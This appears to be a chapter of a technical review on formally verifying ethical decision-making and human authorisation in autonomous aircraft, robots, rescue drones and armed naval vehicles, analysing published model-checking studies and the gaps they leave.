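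In one test scenario, an intruder approaches head-on and fails to get out of the way. The agent turns right, as the Rules require, but the sensor still reports the intruder. All the agent's remaining plans involve turning right again, so it sends its goal and a list of relevant principles to an external planner. The planner returns three new plans and labels each with the principles it risks breaking. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft or something on the ground, and breaks the 500-foot rule. The agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent then returns to base, which works.

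The agent sends the planner the principles but not their ranking. Dennis and colleagues chose this so the policy could stay private, which a military user with secret ROE would also want.

In the 2011 study, the team had allowed for a justified left turn by rewriting the head-on rule. Ethan leaves the rule unchanged and lets the agent break it when the alternatives are worse. *Formal Raising* (2026), a recent proposal for building verifiable ethical rules into AI systems, adopts the same approach as a general policy. Its specification ranks a rule about protecting life above one about truthfulness, and has no clause permitting lies that protect life. ROE collect exceptions quickly as commanders add supplemental measures, so people encoding ROE might welcome a method that doesn't need exceptions. The drawback is that when rules conflict, the agent's choice depends entirely on how they are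 ranked.

### Comparing two plans

The ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to make the statement φ false or to let it become false. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles with a total order, so for any two principles, either one is worse to break than the other or they are equally bad. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates these definitions, which include a dummy principle that no plan can break. This principle is ranked as the least serious, so that a plan with no breaches ranks above any plan that has one.

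The 2013 prototype starts from four general principles. The worst to break is "do not harm people", followed by "do not harm animals", "do not damage self" and "do not damage property". These are too abstract to apply directly, since moving ten metres to the left might kill someone on the ground but is probably harmless in the air. The engineer therefore writes a concrete list for each flight phase and gives every entry a numerical rank, with higher ranks for worse breaches.

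The agent compares two plans by the worst breach in each. It prefers the plan whose worst breach has the lower rank, however many lesser breaches that plan has. If the worst breaches have equal rank, it prefers the plan with fewer breaches at that rank. If those numbers are equal too, the agent moves down a rank and counts again. Plans with equal counts at every rank are equally ethical.

The autonomous aircraft's brakes have failed. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side.

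| Plan | Principles at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) |
| Continue | Manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left because that plan's worst breach has rank 2. Turning left breaks two principles and continuing breaks only one, but the agent compares the plans' worst breaches first and makes its choice without counting how many principles each plan breaks.

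The emergency landing does require counting breaches at each rank. The aircraft is low on fuel, has found no safe landing site, and receives three suggestions, all of which break the 500-foot rule (rank 2). Landing in a field with people in it also risks hitting them (5). Landing in a field with overhead power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3) and the aircraft itself (1). Landing on an empty public road risks damage to infrastructure (4). The aircraft rules out the field with people first, because only that option has a rank 5 breach. The other two tie with one breach each at rank 4, but the field with power lines has one breach at rank 3 and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road. The 2024 version adds an empty field, which breaks no rules, so the aircraft chooses it whenever it is available.

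Not all summaries of this procedure match it. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a set of slides from a talk, gives a simpler tie-break, under which the plan with more breaches is worse if the worst breaches are equally bad. Suppose plans A and B each break a different principle of rank 4, A also breaks two principles of rank 1, and B also breaks one of rank 3. A is better under the 2013 definition because it breaks nothing at rank 3, but B is better under the slide's rule because it has two breaches to A's three. A slide is not a specification, but a commander would probably approve a similar summary while the program ran the definition.

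### One breach against ten

Mathematicians call this kind of comparison lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If plan A breaks the top principle once and plan B breaks only lower-ranked principles, the agent chooses B, no matter how many breaches B involves.

Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan violates a principle, not how severe or how likely the harm is. A plan that risks hitting one person and a plan that risks hitting fifty each count as one breach of "do not collide with people", so the agent has no preference between them. If one plan carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of hitting someone and another is certain to black out a city, the agent chooses the blackout.

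The count also depends on how finely an engineer divides the principles. If separate principles for buildings and vehicles replace "do not damage property", one crash can count twice. Dennis and Fisher (2018) acknowledge this problem in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, noting that Ethan treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate matters although both concern safety. They say the field lacks an understanding of what should count as a single item and how far each item should be annotated with its severity and uncertainty.

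### What the model checker covered

The claim to verify is that the agent breaks a principle only when its other options are no better. AJPF has no vocabulary for ethics. The team therefore made Ethan store the relevant facts as beliefs: which plans apply, which ones the agent has tried, and what each of them breaks. In the intruder scenario, φ3 is the principle about objects on the ground and φ4 the one about aircraft. One of the properties reads:

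□(B concern(φ3) ⇒ B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))

If the agent believes that its chosen plan breaks φ3, it also believes that every untried plan breaks φ3 or φ4. Each of the four principles has a formula like this, which lists that principle and those after it. The environment model let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so any of the three plans could succeed or fail. AJPF verified each formula in 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states. These figures apply only to the 2013 prototype and the intruder scenario.

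Dennis and Slavkovik later described the Ethan result, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, as showing that the agent selects a plan only if all the others break something more serious. The four formulas of 2013 guarantee less. They also allow a plan when the others break something equally serious, and they do not detect a wrong choice between plans tied in this way. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent picks the emergency landing over the return to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing breaks two further principles, so it is the worse choice under the ordering. All four formulas still hold, because the return to base breaks φ4 too. The 2013 paper mentions that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. To catch this case, one of them would have to compare the lesser breaches.

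Over the years the team explored the possibilities in three ways, which Dennis sets out in her slides.

| What AJPF varied | What stayed fixed | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Which principles each plan breaks | Nothing about the plans, which were anonymous | The agent picks the least unethical plan |
| Which plans are available | The plans and their breaches | The aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available |
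| Whether each plan succeeds | The plans and their breaches | The agent picks the least unethical plan |

The intruder check varied whether plans succeeded. The landing check varied which sites were available, and four possible sites give only sixteen combinations, including the one with no site. The check with anonymous plans would be the most useful for ROE. As Dennis and Slavkovik explain, the team replaced the planner with a random component that attached every combination of breaches to its plans. Such a proof does not depend on anyone having thought of the right emergency, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With four principles, a plan can have sixteen different sets of breaches, so three plans give 4,096 combinations before any plan has been tried. The 2013 paper leaves open how the approach scales.

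It also concedes that the additional beliefs, which exist only for the checker, are part of the running program and could affect what it does. The authors call this undesirable and would have preferred a richer property language, but adapting AJPF was outside the scope of their work.

### A gun beside a hospital

The following case is invented, and no published study has checked it. A drone is escorting a supply convoy when the convoy comes under fire from a gun beside a hospital. The drone's policy has three principles: do not strike near a protected site (rank 3), do not leave the convoy undefended (rank 2), and do not leave the assigned area (rank 1). The planner generates three options: strike the gun, hold fire, or leave the area and lay a smokescreen to hide the convoy.

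The drone lays the smokescreen, since that breaks only the rank 1 principle. If it has no smoke, it holds fire. Swapping the two higher ranks makes leaving the convoy undefended the worst breach, so a drone without smoke strikes the gun beside the hospital. Both drones pass verification because each follows its policy exactly. Each would do the same whether the convoy carried two drivers or two hundred soldiers, and whether the hospital was full or empty. The IHL rule of proportionality requires comparing the civilian harm expected from a particular attack with its military advantage, and a fixed ranking of principles cannot express a comparison of amounts.

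Using Ethan in a weapon raises two further problems: the ranking applies only once the ordinary plans have run out, and Ethan treats those plans as ethical. If "return fire when the convoy is attacked" were one of the drone's ordinary plans, the drone would carry it out without comparing it with the rule on protected sites. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a related example from Bringsjord and colleagues, in which a robot guarding a prisoner of war has to decide whether to answer an attack with violence. One module handles self-defence and another handles detainees. Bringsjord's group argues that the underlying architecture must be capable of ethical reasoning so that it can predict and prevent such conflicts.

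The other problem is that no principle in an Ethan policy is absolute. The agent will break even its highest principle if every available plan does so. This is sensible for a civil aircraft with no brakes, because doing nothing may be the worst choice. A weapon can nearly always hold its fire, but Ethan can select that option only if the planner includes it. A designer would have to guarantee that it does, and would be wise to keep the most serious prohibitions out of the ranking and verify them separately, like the rule on firing without permission in the previous section.

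Some researchers use prohibitions alone. Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* adapts the Ethan aircraft example to a model in which every action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The aircraft taxis around obstacles to take off, and the model removes any move that would lead to a forbidden action and has the aircraft stay where it is. The checks take roughly 40 to 116 milliseconds for layouts with between 3 and 40 obstacles. The model does not address the brake failure, because staying put requires an aircraft that can stop.

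### Who ranks the principles

Dennis and colleagues state that people outside the system supply and rank the agent's ethical principles, and they drew their scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. This is reasonable for a prototype, but the paper also shows how easily a ranking goes wrong. The general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the airport list treats damage to the runway lights as worse than damage to the aircraft. The numbers in the printed program's airport list are also reversed, with damage to the aircraft at 4 and collision with a manned aircraft at 1. An agent that applied the ordering to those numbers would drive into the manned aircraft. The reversed numbers are presumably a misprint, since the paper reports that the agent turned left.

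One response is to show the ranking to the people it affects and ask them to approve it. Dennis and Fisher argue in their 2024 paper that approval is not enough, and they support this with an error they made with Juno, a system that can apply several ethical theories. They modelled a fire at night in a smart home that could control the lights and tell people to evacuate. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The home followed the principle of double effect, which allows a good action to have a bad side effect but forbids using something bad as a means to the good result. People needed light to see their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety that had a negative value. The rule therefore forbade the evacuation, and the home left everyone inside.

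Most people would readily approve those two values. Juno's developers also missed the consequence, and at the time they could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain of events that leads to safety.

They accept that many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so an engineer cannot just specify that the system does the right thing. They propose checking two more modest kinds of property. The first is that the program follows its stated theory, for instance that it always takes the least bad option according to its policy. The second is that the system chooses the action specified in advance as correct for a particular scenario. For example, the home should evacuate in a fire at any time of day, and the aircraft should land on a road only when there is no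 empty field. A scenario check on the brake failure would expose the upside-down ranks, whereas a check that the agent follows its policy might pass if the engineer had copied the ranks from the faulty file.

Scenario checks help where people agree about the scenario, but they don't settle the hospital case if two commanders would decide it differently. Dennis and Fisher present their two categories only as a first step. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) addresses disagreement more directly by using several moral theories at once. It estimates how likely each course of action is to end in an outcome that would be wrong in hindsight under those theories, given what else the agent could have done, and chooses the course with the lowest probability. Disagreement is less of a problem for ROE than for ethics in general, because a commander has the authority to decide between conflicting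 orders. The commander still has to make that decision before the mission, for every pair of principles, and within the law.

### Who labels the plans

Ethan can choose well only if its plans are labelled accurately and in enough detail. Suppose the planner overlooks the member of staff in the brake failure. Turning right then carries one label, damage to the aircraft, while turning left still carries two. The agent turns right and hits the person, even though every verified property holds. The 2024 paper describes the emergency landing using only the four general principles, and labels both the power lines and the road as risks to property. The two plans therefore tie, and the ordering no longer favours the road.

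The team wrote the plans for each scenario by hand rather than building a planner that could produce such labels, because they were studying what the agent does with the plans. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that the field tends to assume, usually without saying so, that the ethical reasoner will receive detailed and sometimes subtle information about the situation. As a remedy, Dennis and Fisher sketched a design in 2018 in which separate components each assess one matter, such as safety or privacy, and pass their findings to an arbiter that chooses. Engineers could then verify the arbiter with a model checker and test the accuracy of the other components by whatever methods suit them. Dennis and Fisher do not claim that the design solves the problem. Predicting the consequences of a plan is a large task in itself, which later robot experiments took up.

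### Whether harms form a single order

According to Dennis and Slavkovik, Ethan's ethics derives from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that no absolute moral theory is possible and instead offered a set of duties, including keeping faith, making amends and not injuring others. Each duty counts for or against an action in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that such principles do not themselves determine how to weigh them against each other when several apply. Ethan ranks them in a fixed order, which adds a strong assumption to the list of duties. The order implies, for example, that the slightest injury to a person is worse than any amount of damage to property.

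Ethan can order the rules differently in each flight phase because each phase has its own list, but this works only while the agent is in one context at a time. Dennis and colleagues consider an aircraft that is in two contexts at once, one ranking φ2 above φ1 and the other ranking φ3 above φ1. Neither list ranks φ2 against φ3, so the agent cannot tell whether a plan that breaks φ2 is better or worse than one that breaks φ3. They leave this problem to future work, along with contexts that the designer did not foresee.

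Military contexts often overlap. The drone in the invented case is escorting a convoy and flying near a hospital, and two different officers may have written the rules for each. Ranking φ2 and φ3 would give the drone an answer that neither officer had chosen. *Formal Raising* counts breaches from the highest priority down, much as Ethan does, but its model also reports when it cannot reach a decision. A weapon could send such a report to a human operator and hold its fire while waiting, provided that the operator can answer in time to protect the convoy.

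## Robots and drone teams checked for harm and human control

Ethan could compare plans only after someone had labelled each plan with the principles it might break. A robot that predicts the consequences of its own actions could supply those labels itself, and a separate component could then block the harmful actions. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed such a component for armed robots and called it an ethical governor. It sits between the weapon's controller and the hardware that carries out the controller's commands. It stops a lethal action if the action would break a stored rule from IHL or the ROE, if no order requires it, or if it would cause too much collateral damage for the importance of the target. Arkin's Mobile Robot Lab describes the aim on its project page, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, as "an artificial conscience" for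 a robot. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design.

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small, wheeled civilian robot that researchers later verified. The robot has a "consequence engine", which simulates what would happen after each action the robot could take. The engine compares all the available actions, whereas Arkin's governor checks an action that the controller has already proposed. The engine can therefore pick an action that the robot's ordinary goals would never lead to, such as driving into someone's path to keep them from falling into a hole.

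In the laboratory, other small robots played the humans. They headed for the hole but avoided collisions, so the first robot could turn them away by blocking their path. With one "human", it succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes a run in which the robot dithered and saved neither. Winfield and his co-authors do not claim that the robot is ethical in any sense an ethicist might accept.

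### How the consequence engine chooses

The original engine was a Python program, and AJPF can run only Java. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore wrote a new version, which took them less than a week. It works like this:

1. The robot lists the actions it can take, each of which is a move to some square on a grid.
2. The engine simulates each action and records whether the robot or a human would have a collision or fall into the hole.
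3. It gives each outcome a score: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall.
4. It adds up the humans' scores for each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot.
5. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

Suppose a human is walking towards the hole and the robot has three options. This example is invented, but the scores come from the 2015 study.

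| Action | Human's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the goal | 10 | 0 |
| Block the human by a clear route | 4 | 4 |
| Block the human at the edge, then fall in | 4 | 14 |

The engine rules out driving to the goal because the human would fall. The two blocking moves both score 4 for the human, so the engine chooses between them by the robot's own score, and the robot takes the clear route.

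Because the engine adds scores, it can treat two people falling as worse than one, which Ethan's ranking could not. But adding scores also means that enough lesser harms can outweigh a greater one. Three people colliding with the robot would score 12 in total, so the engine would let one person fall, which scores 10, to spare them. The study had only two humans, so this never came up.

Any harm to a human outweighs any harm to the robot. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot make an exception when the robot could escape destruction just by moving "too close" to someone. A weapons engine that ranked civilians above the military objective in the same way would reject an attack with the slightest expected civilian harm if any option harmless to civilians existed. If it ranked the objective first, it would consider civilian harm only when choosing between options that served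 the objective equally well. The IHL rule of proportionality lies somewhere between these two rankings.

### The robot on the grid

The first check placed the robot and two humans along one side of a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot can reach any square in one move, and at each step each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not verify that the humans never fall, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human, and the robot cannot cross it.

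Dennis and colleagues then tried a weaker property, that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall. The property held for both humans, which is surprising because the robot should sometimes have had to choose between them. They traced the result to an accident of the layout. The robot cannot detect danger until a human has moved, and by then it has always moved to the same far corner. Whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole blocked its path to human 2. The property applies only when the robot believes it has a safe path, so the program passed.

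AJPF can check whether something can happen but not how likely it is, so the team exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Although the robot had satisfied the same property for both humans, the PRISM results showed that human 1 never falls and human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875.

These figures are exact for the grid but predict the physical robots' performance poorly. On the grid, the robot always saves at least one human and saves both in about 28% of runs. In the laboratory, it saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can go anywhere in a single step. The humans also move or wait at random on the grid, whereas in the laboratory they advanced steadily.

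### Correct choices from uncertain predictions

The second check removed the grid. In place of the simulator, the team used a component that attached random outcomes to four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes (the human falls, the human collides, the robot falls, the robot collides), which makes 65,536 cases, and AJPF explored them all. One property that it verified was:

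□((B selected(a<sub>1</sub>) ∧ B human_falls(a<sub>1</sub>)) ⇒ (B human_falls(a<sub>2</sub>) ∧ B human_falls(a<sub>3</sub>) ∧ B human_falls(a<sub>4</sub>)))

If the engine selects an action that it predicts will end with a human falling, it predicts the same for every other action. Similar formulas cover the other outcomes. The formulas have the same gap as Ethan's, because they would still hold if the engine chose an action in which both the human and the robot fall when only the human would fall under another action.

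This proof is evidence that the engine chooses correctly among the outcomes it has predicted, but not that the predictions are correct, because the proof used made-up predictions generated by the checker. Suppose an armed drone had such an engine, and its simulator underestimated the blast radius of a bomb. The engine would predict no harm to the people in the house next door and might well select the bomb, even though every verified property would still hold. Dennis and colleagues say that the simulator limits the performance of the whole system.

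The engine also simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move may leave the robot with only harmful ones. The robot's opening move to the far corner may be an example. Nobody was in danger yet, so the robot chose the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and human 2.

### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied the work to humanoid robots and tried to reduce the difference between the program that runs on the robot and the one that is checked. They wrote the robot's ethical rules with a BDI library for Python and automatically translated them into a form that AJPF could check. They also added a log that records the robot's beliefs, options and reasons at each decision, and a planner that suggests new actions when all the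 existing ones would endanger a human.

The test rules were the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The team chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and does not recommend them for practical use. The robot now compares tasks on three measures in order, instead of adding up scores. It considers the human's distance from danger, then how well the task carries out a human's order, then its own distance from danger. It treats two tasks as equal on a measure if both are good enough, so that a small change in a sensor reading does not reverse its choice.

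In one trial, a second robot stood in for a human walking towards a dangerous object. The planner generated three possible interception points, and the ethical robot chose the one that kept the human out of danger with the least risk to itself. The simulator's estimates of the walking times were wrong, so the robot met the human from the side instead of waiting in the human's path. It still succeeded because it replanned about once a second and the robots walked at only two and four centimetres per second. A weapon can also replan, but usually only until it fires.

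AJPF then checked one property for each law, using random results for the comparisons between tasks. With two tasks, each check took less than a minute. With three, the team stopped the checker after a week. AJPF also checked whether the robot eventually chooses a task, and this property quickly failed. The random results could be circular, with task 1 safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then best, so the robot chooses none.

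Real distances cannot form a circle like this, so the team excluded these inputs. With three tasks, the checks then took between 64 and 76 hours for each law and explored 1,708,076 states. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof that the comparisons never go in circles, which also assumes that no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. If the two best tasks tied exactly, the robot would again choose neither. Choosing nothing is harmless for a weapon that holds its fire by default, but not for one that is choosing how to break off an attack.

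The team considers three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. In the trial above, however, the robot compared those three with two existing destinations, so it was choosing among five. The printed formula for the first law also reverses the two tasks. Read literally, it forbids the robot to choose the task that is safer for the human. The mistake is presumably only in the paper, because the explanation beside the formula is correct and AJPF would have rejected the literal version.

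### Commanders and drones in one model

The humans in these studies are people to be protected, and at most they give the robot a destination. To check a rule that a drone needs an operator's permission, the engineer must also model the operator. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023), which extends earlier work by Abeywickrama, Cirstea and Ramchurn, does this for unarmed drones that search for casualties after a disaster. It uses MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems.

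The model has eleven agents. One team consists of two drones, two "bronze" commanders, a "silver" commander and a planning program. A smaller team has one of each, and the eleventh agent is the environment that both teams share. Bronze commanders watch the video and can fly a drone by hand, while silver commanders set the tasks. MCMAS represents people and machines in the same way, with private states, a list of actions the agent may take in each state, and rules for how its state changes when it or another agent acts. When a commander may take several actions, the checker tries them all.

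In these formulas AG takes the place of □, and AX p means that p holds at the next step, however the run continues. A safety formula for intruders reads:

AG(intruder_or_too_high ⇒ AX emergency_avoid)

A drone that detects an intruder, or rises above its safe altitude, must begin its emergency behaviour at the next step. This is stricter than the "eventually" in the formula for the Executive, although a step in the model has no fixed length in seconds. Other formulas require that the drones stay on the ground in dangerous weather and that the silver commander receive a warning when a drone enters a no-fly zone.

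The team uses "controllability" to mean a sensible division of authority, which does not always favour the human. A bronze commander may ask to take over a drone, but the drone refuses while it is avoiding an intruder or running out of battery. A similar check on a weapon could show a commander exactly when the system would refuse a takeover, so that someone could decide whether those refusals were acceptable.

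MCMAS checked all 31 formulas in about 9.5 seconds, on a model with about 7 × 10<sup>38</sup> reachable states. AJPF had needed about three days for fewer than two million states. MCMAS can be so much faster because it represents huge sets of states by compact logical expressions instead of visiting them one at a time. However, it checked a hand-written model, not the code a drone would run.

### A commander who refuses

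In the scenario closest to a decision about force, a failing drone has to crash into either the team's own hangar, which holds aircraft and critical equipment, or a public car park. It needs the silver commander's authorisation to choose the hangar. With shortened names, the formulas are:

- AG(considers_hangar ⇒ AX requests_authorisation)
- AG(requests_authorisation ⇒ AX(authorised ∨ refused))
- AG(authorised ⇒ AX crashes_into_hangar)
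- AG(refused ⇒ AX crashes_into_car_park)

The model checker MCMAS found that a requirement for the commander's authorisation failed, and it produced a counterexample in which the commander refused. The team reasonably uses this trace to explain to an engineer why the drone is not permitted to crash into the hangar. However, the trace does not reveal a fault in the drone, because a requirement that the commander give authorisation will fail in any model where the commander can refuse.

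These four formulas do not establish the more important property, that the drone can never crash into the hangar without authorisation. They specify what happens after the drone considers the hangar, asks the commander or receives a reply. If a programming error sent a drone with a dead radio straight into the hangar, without it considering the choice or asking anyone, all four formulas would still hold. The model may well contain no such run, but proving that would take a formula requiring authorisation before any crash into the hangar.

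### Permission to fire as a property

The earlier formula for firing only with a commander's permission already starts from the shot. A version for MCMAS can also name the target:

AG(fires(t) ⇒ K<sub>drone</sub> permitted(t))

Whenever the drone fires at target t, it knows that the operator has permitted an attack on t and has not withdrawn the permission. K stands for knowledge, which MCMAS can express. Knowledge is stronger than the belief used in AJPF because an agent can believe something false, but it knows a statement only if the statement is true in every state of the model that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Naming the target prevents the drone from using permission to attack one vehicle as permission to attack another.

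If this property held, no shot could occur without permission anywhere in the model, including after a restart, a lost connection or a change of operator, when testers could easily overlook a fault. An engineer should not copy the third hangar formula, however, because AG(authorised ⇒ AX fires) would turn permission into an order to shoot at the next step and leave the operator no time to change their mind.

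What each agent knows in the model depends on how messages travel. In MCMAS, every agent can observe every other agent's actions at once. The 2023 team admits that this may be unrealistic, though it used the feature only where agents had to coordinate. A drone in such a model would know immediately that a permission had been withdrawn, but a real drone might miss the message because of a hill or jamming, or receive a forged permission from an enemy. An engineer could model this by adding the radio link as another agent that can delay, lose or forge messages. The property would then probably fail until the design included safeguards, such as signed messages and permissions that expire unless the operator renews them.

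The second hangar formula requires the commander to answer at the next step, so a model that satisfies it cannot include a commander who is busy, asleep or cut off. A model for weapons should also include a commander who doesn't answer, and the drone should hold its fire while it waits.

### Whether the operator could judge

In the model, a commander's approval is a single step, so the permission formula holds whether the commander studied the video for ten minutes or pressed the button to silence an alarm. The 2023 study's scenario mentions commanders who tire, lose focus or have too many drones to watch, and suggests headsets that monitor their attention so that the system can decide whether to give them control. But none of the paper's formulas includes attention or fatigue.

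An engineer could write some of the conditions for good judgement into the model. For example, the drone might accept an approval only if the operator's screen had shown the target, the people nearby and the expected damage, and the picture was recent. With a checker that handles time, the engineer could also require a minimum interval between the request and the approval. These properties would catch a design in which the drone requests permission before sending the pictures.

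They would not establish that thirty seconds is long enough, that the pictures show what matters, or that an operator who has approved forty correct requests still checks the next one properly. That takes trials with operators, including some where experimenters insert wrong requests and count how many the operators refuse. The 2023 team leaves user tests to future work. In its own study, the engineer read the traces and judged whether the model had resolved a dilemma properly.

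## Naval mission orders checked before launch

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, checks the orders a commander gives to a vehicle. These orders change far more often than the vehicle's own program, which the checks on the Executive, Ethan and the laboratory robots examined directly or through a model. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* how naval staff could write orders for an unmanned boat, submarine or aircraft and check them for gaps and contradictions before launch. They hold that people must supervise any unmanned system capable of lethal force, and they want its software to follow human orders instead of reasoning about ethics.

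Experience at sea led the group to prefer simple software. In the 1990s it tested Phoenix, an underwater vehicle whose top-level program drew its own inferences in first-order logic. Phoenix worked, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they described each mission as a finite set of steps with fixed links between them, and proved the missions correct by checking every possible outcome. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints, which the group turned to in the 2010s.

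### From a plan to an approved order

A planner first divides the mission into goals, such as "locate the merchant ship". Each goal can end in success, failure or exception, and the order specifies which goal comes next in each case. A goal fails only when the vehicle can no longer achieve it. It ends in exception when the vehicle detects that continuing would violate a constraint, although the published orders also use exceptions for unexpected problems.

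The planner writes the goals and their links in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured format that both people and programs can read. *SailorOverboard.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) uses AVCL to set out eight goals for a drone that helps when a sailor falls overboard. The drone flies to the sailor's best known position. If it succeeds, it watches the sailor until the rescue is over. If it fails, it searches, and if the search fails too, it returns for recovery.

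At this stage, a planner can write ROE into the order as conditions for a goal's success or failure, authority granted in advance, time limits on that authority, or constraints such as safe zones.

Software can check that an AVCL file has the right format, but a file in the right format may still make no sense. The next step therefore translates the order into the terms of the Mission Execution Ontology (MEO). An ontology is a formal vocabulary with logical rules about how its terms relate, and this one covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. The translation breaks the order into short statements. Here is part of a goal from the Naval Postgraduate School's translation of an order about pirates:

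`:PSMD32.3 meo:hasNextOnSuccess :PSMD33.0 ; meo:hasNextOnFailure :PSMD14.0 ; meo:hasNextOnException :PSMD99.0`

A program called a reasoner applies the ontology's rules to these statements and looks for contradictions. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes two relations that can be used to check whether the chosen vehicle is suitable for the order. "canExecute" links a vehicle to the goals it can complete, and "canIdentify" links it to the constraints whose imminent violation it can recognise. The planner can also search the statements with SPARQL, a query language, for example to list goals that can lead back to themselves.

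After these checks, the planner rehearses the mission in a simulator called the AUV Workbench and revises the order if something goes wrong. An officer then approves the order and should be able to say, "Yes, I understand and approve this human-robot mission". If the officer can't say this, Brutzman and colleagues consider the order probably ill-defined. This is a sensible standard, and most officers would find it easier to apply to a list of goals than to a formula in temporal logic.

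### Defending a merchant ship

The project has four canonical missions, which are worked examples of increasing difficulty. In the first two, the vehicle helps to recover a sailor and tracks a lifeboat beyond the horizon. In the third it defends a merchant ship from pirates, and in the fourth an enemy makes a hospital ship's radio emissions resemble a warship's. The pirate mission is the first in which the vehicle may use lethal force. Brutzman (2019), in *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*, writes the order as 49 goals. These are the most important:

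| Goal | After success | After failure | After exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0 Locate the merchant ship | 13.1 Report position | 21.0 Request guidance | 99.0 Return for recovery |
| 14.9 Has the task changed? | 30.0 Begin warning phase | 14.0 Track the merchant ship | 99.0 |
| 31.0 Confirm mission authorities | 32.0 Identify contacts | 32.0 (by default) | 99.0 |
| 32.3 Confirm identifications | 33.0 Begin warnings | 14.0 | 99.0 |
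| 35.1 Are the pirates retreating? | 14.0 | 35.2 | 99.0 |
| 35.2 Are the pirates attacking? | 40.0 Counterattack | 35.3 Stay close and observe | 99.0 |
| 36.0 Has the task changed? | 37.0 Fire a warning shot | 35.0 Observe | 14.0 |

The drone finds the merchant ship and tracks it from beyond the range of small arms. When new instructions arrive, it contacts the commander to confirm its authority and starts to identify nearby vessels. It photographs each one, records its electronic signals, classifies it as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and reports the result. Goal 32.3 then requires a human commander's approval before the drone proceeds. If the commander refuses, the drone returns to tracking. If the commander approves, it warns the pirates by loudspeaker, light, siren, smoke and radio. If they retreat, it returns to tracking, and if they attack, it shoots "to disable or kill".

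The order has no separate branches for the four categories, so the same goals apply to a boat classed as unknown and to a foe. Neither attack instruction in the file names a target. The order therefore relies on the commander to spot a wrong identification at 32.3 and on the drone's attack software to shoot only at foes.

Tracing the links shows that the drone can reach the warning shot or the counterattack only through the success link at 32.3. The hangar formulas for the disaster drones lacked this kind of guarantee.

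The commander's approval never expires. Once it is given, the drone can keep observing the pirates by looping between 35.0 and 36.0. If they attack hours later, the drone counterattacks on the old approval, and it can attack a second time on the same approval. A commander might want this during a running fight, but probably not after the pirates had swapped boats with a fishing crew. The order could put a time limit on the approval.

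Brutzman and colleagues generally allow a human to authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance, with the authorisation stored in the vehicle's memory, so the commander might not even have seen the boats. For the pirate mission, they want the commander to confirm the identifications, but the file's only indication that this should happen live is a free-text note to contact the commander.

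### An override that the drone never reaches

Goal 43.0 of the pirate order lets people watching an attack interrupt it. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) includes this goal in the counterattack phase, but no other goal in the file leads to it, so the drone never reaches it. Goal 22.0, which tells the drone what to do when fuel is low, has the same fault. An officer who approved the mission from the diagram would expect an override that the drone's order does not provide.

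The following query would find the fault. It is not one of the project's published queries, but it uses the ontology's own terms:

```
SELECT ?goal WHERE {
  ?goal a meo:Goal .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?other meo:hasNextOnSuccess|meo:hasNextOnFailure|meo:hasNextOnException ?goal
  }
}
```

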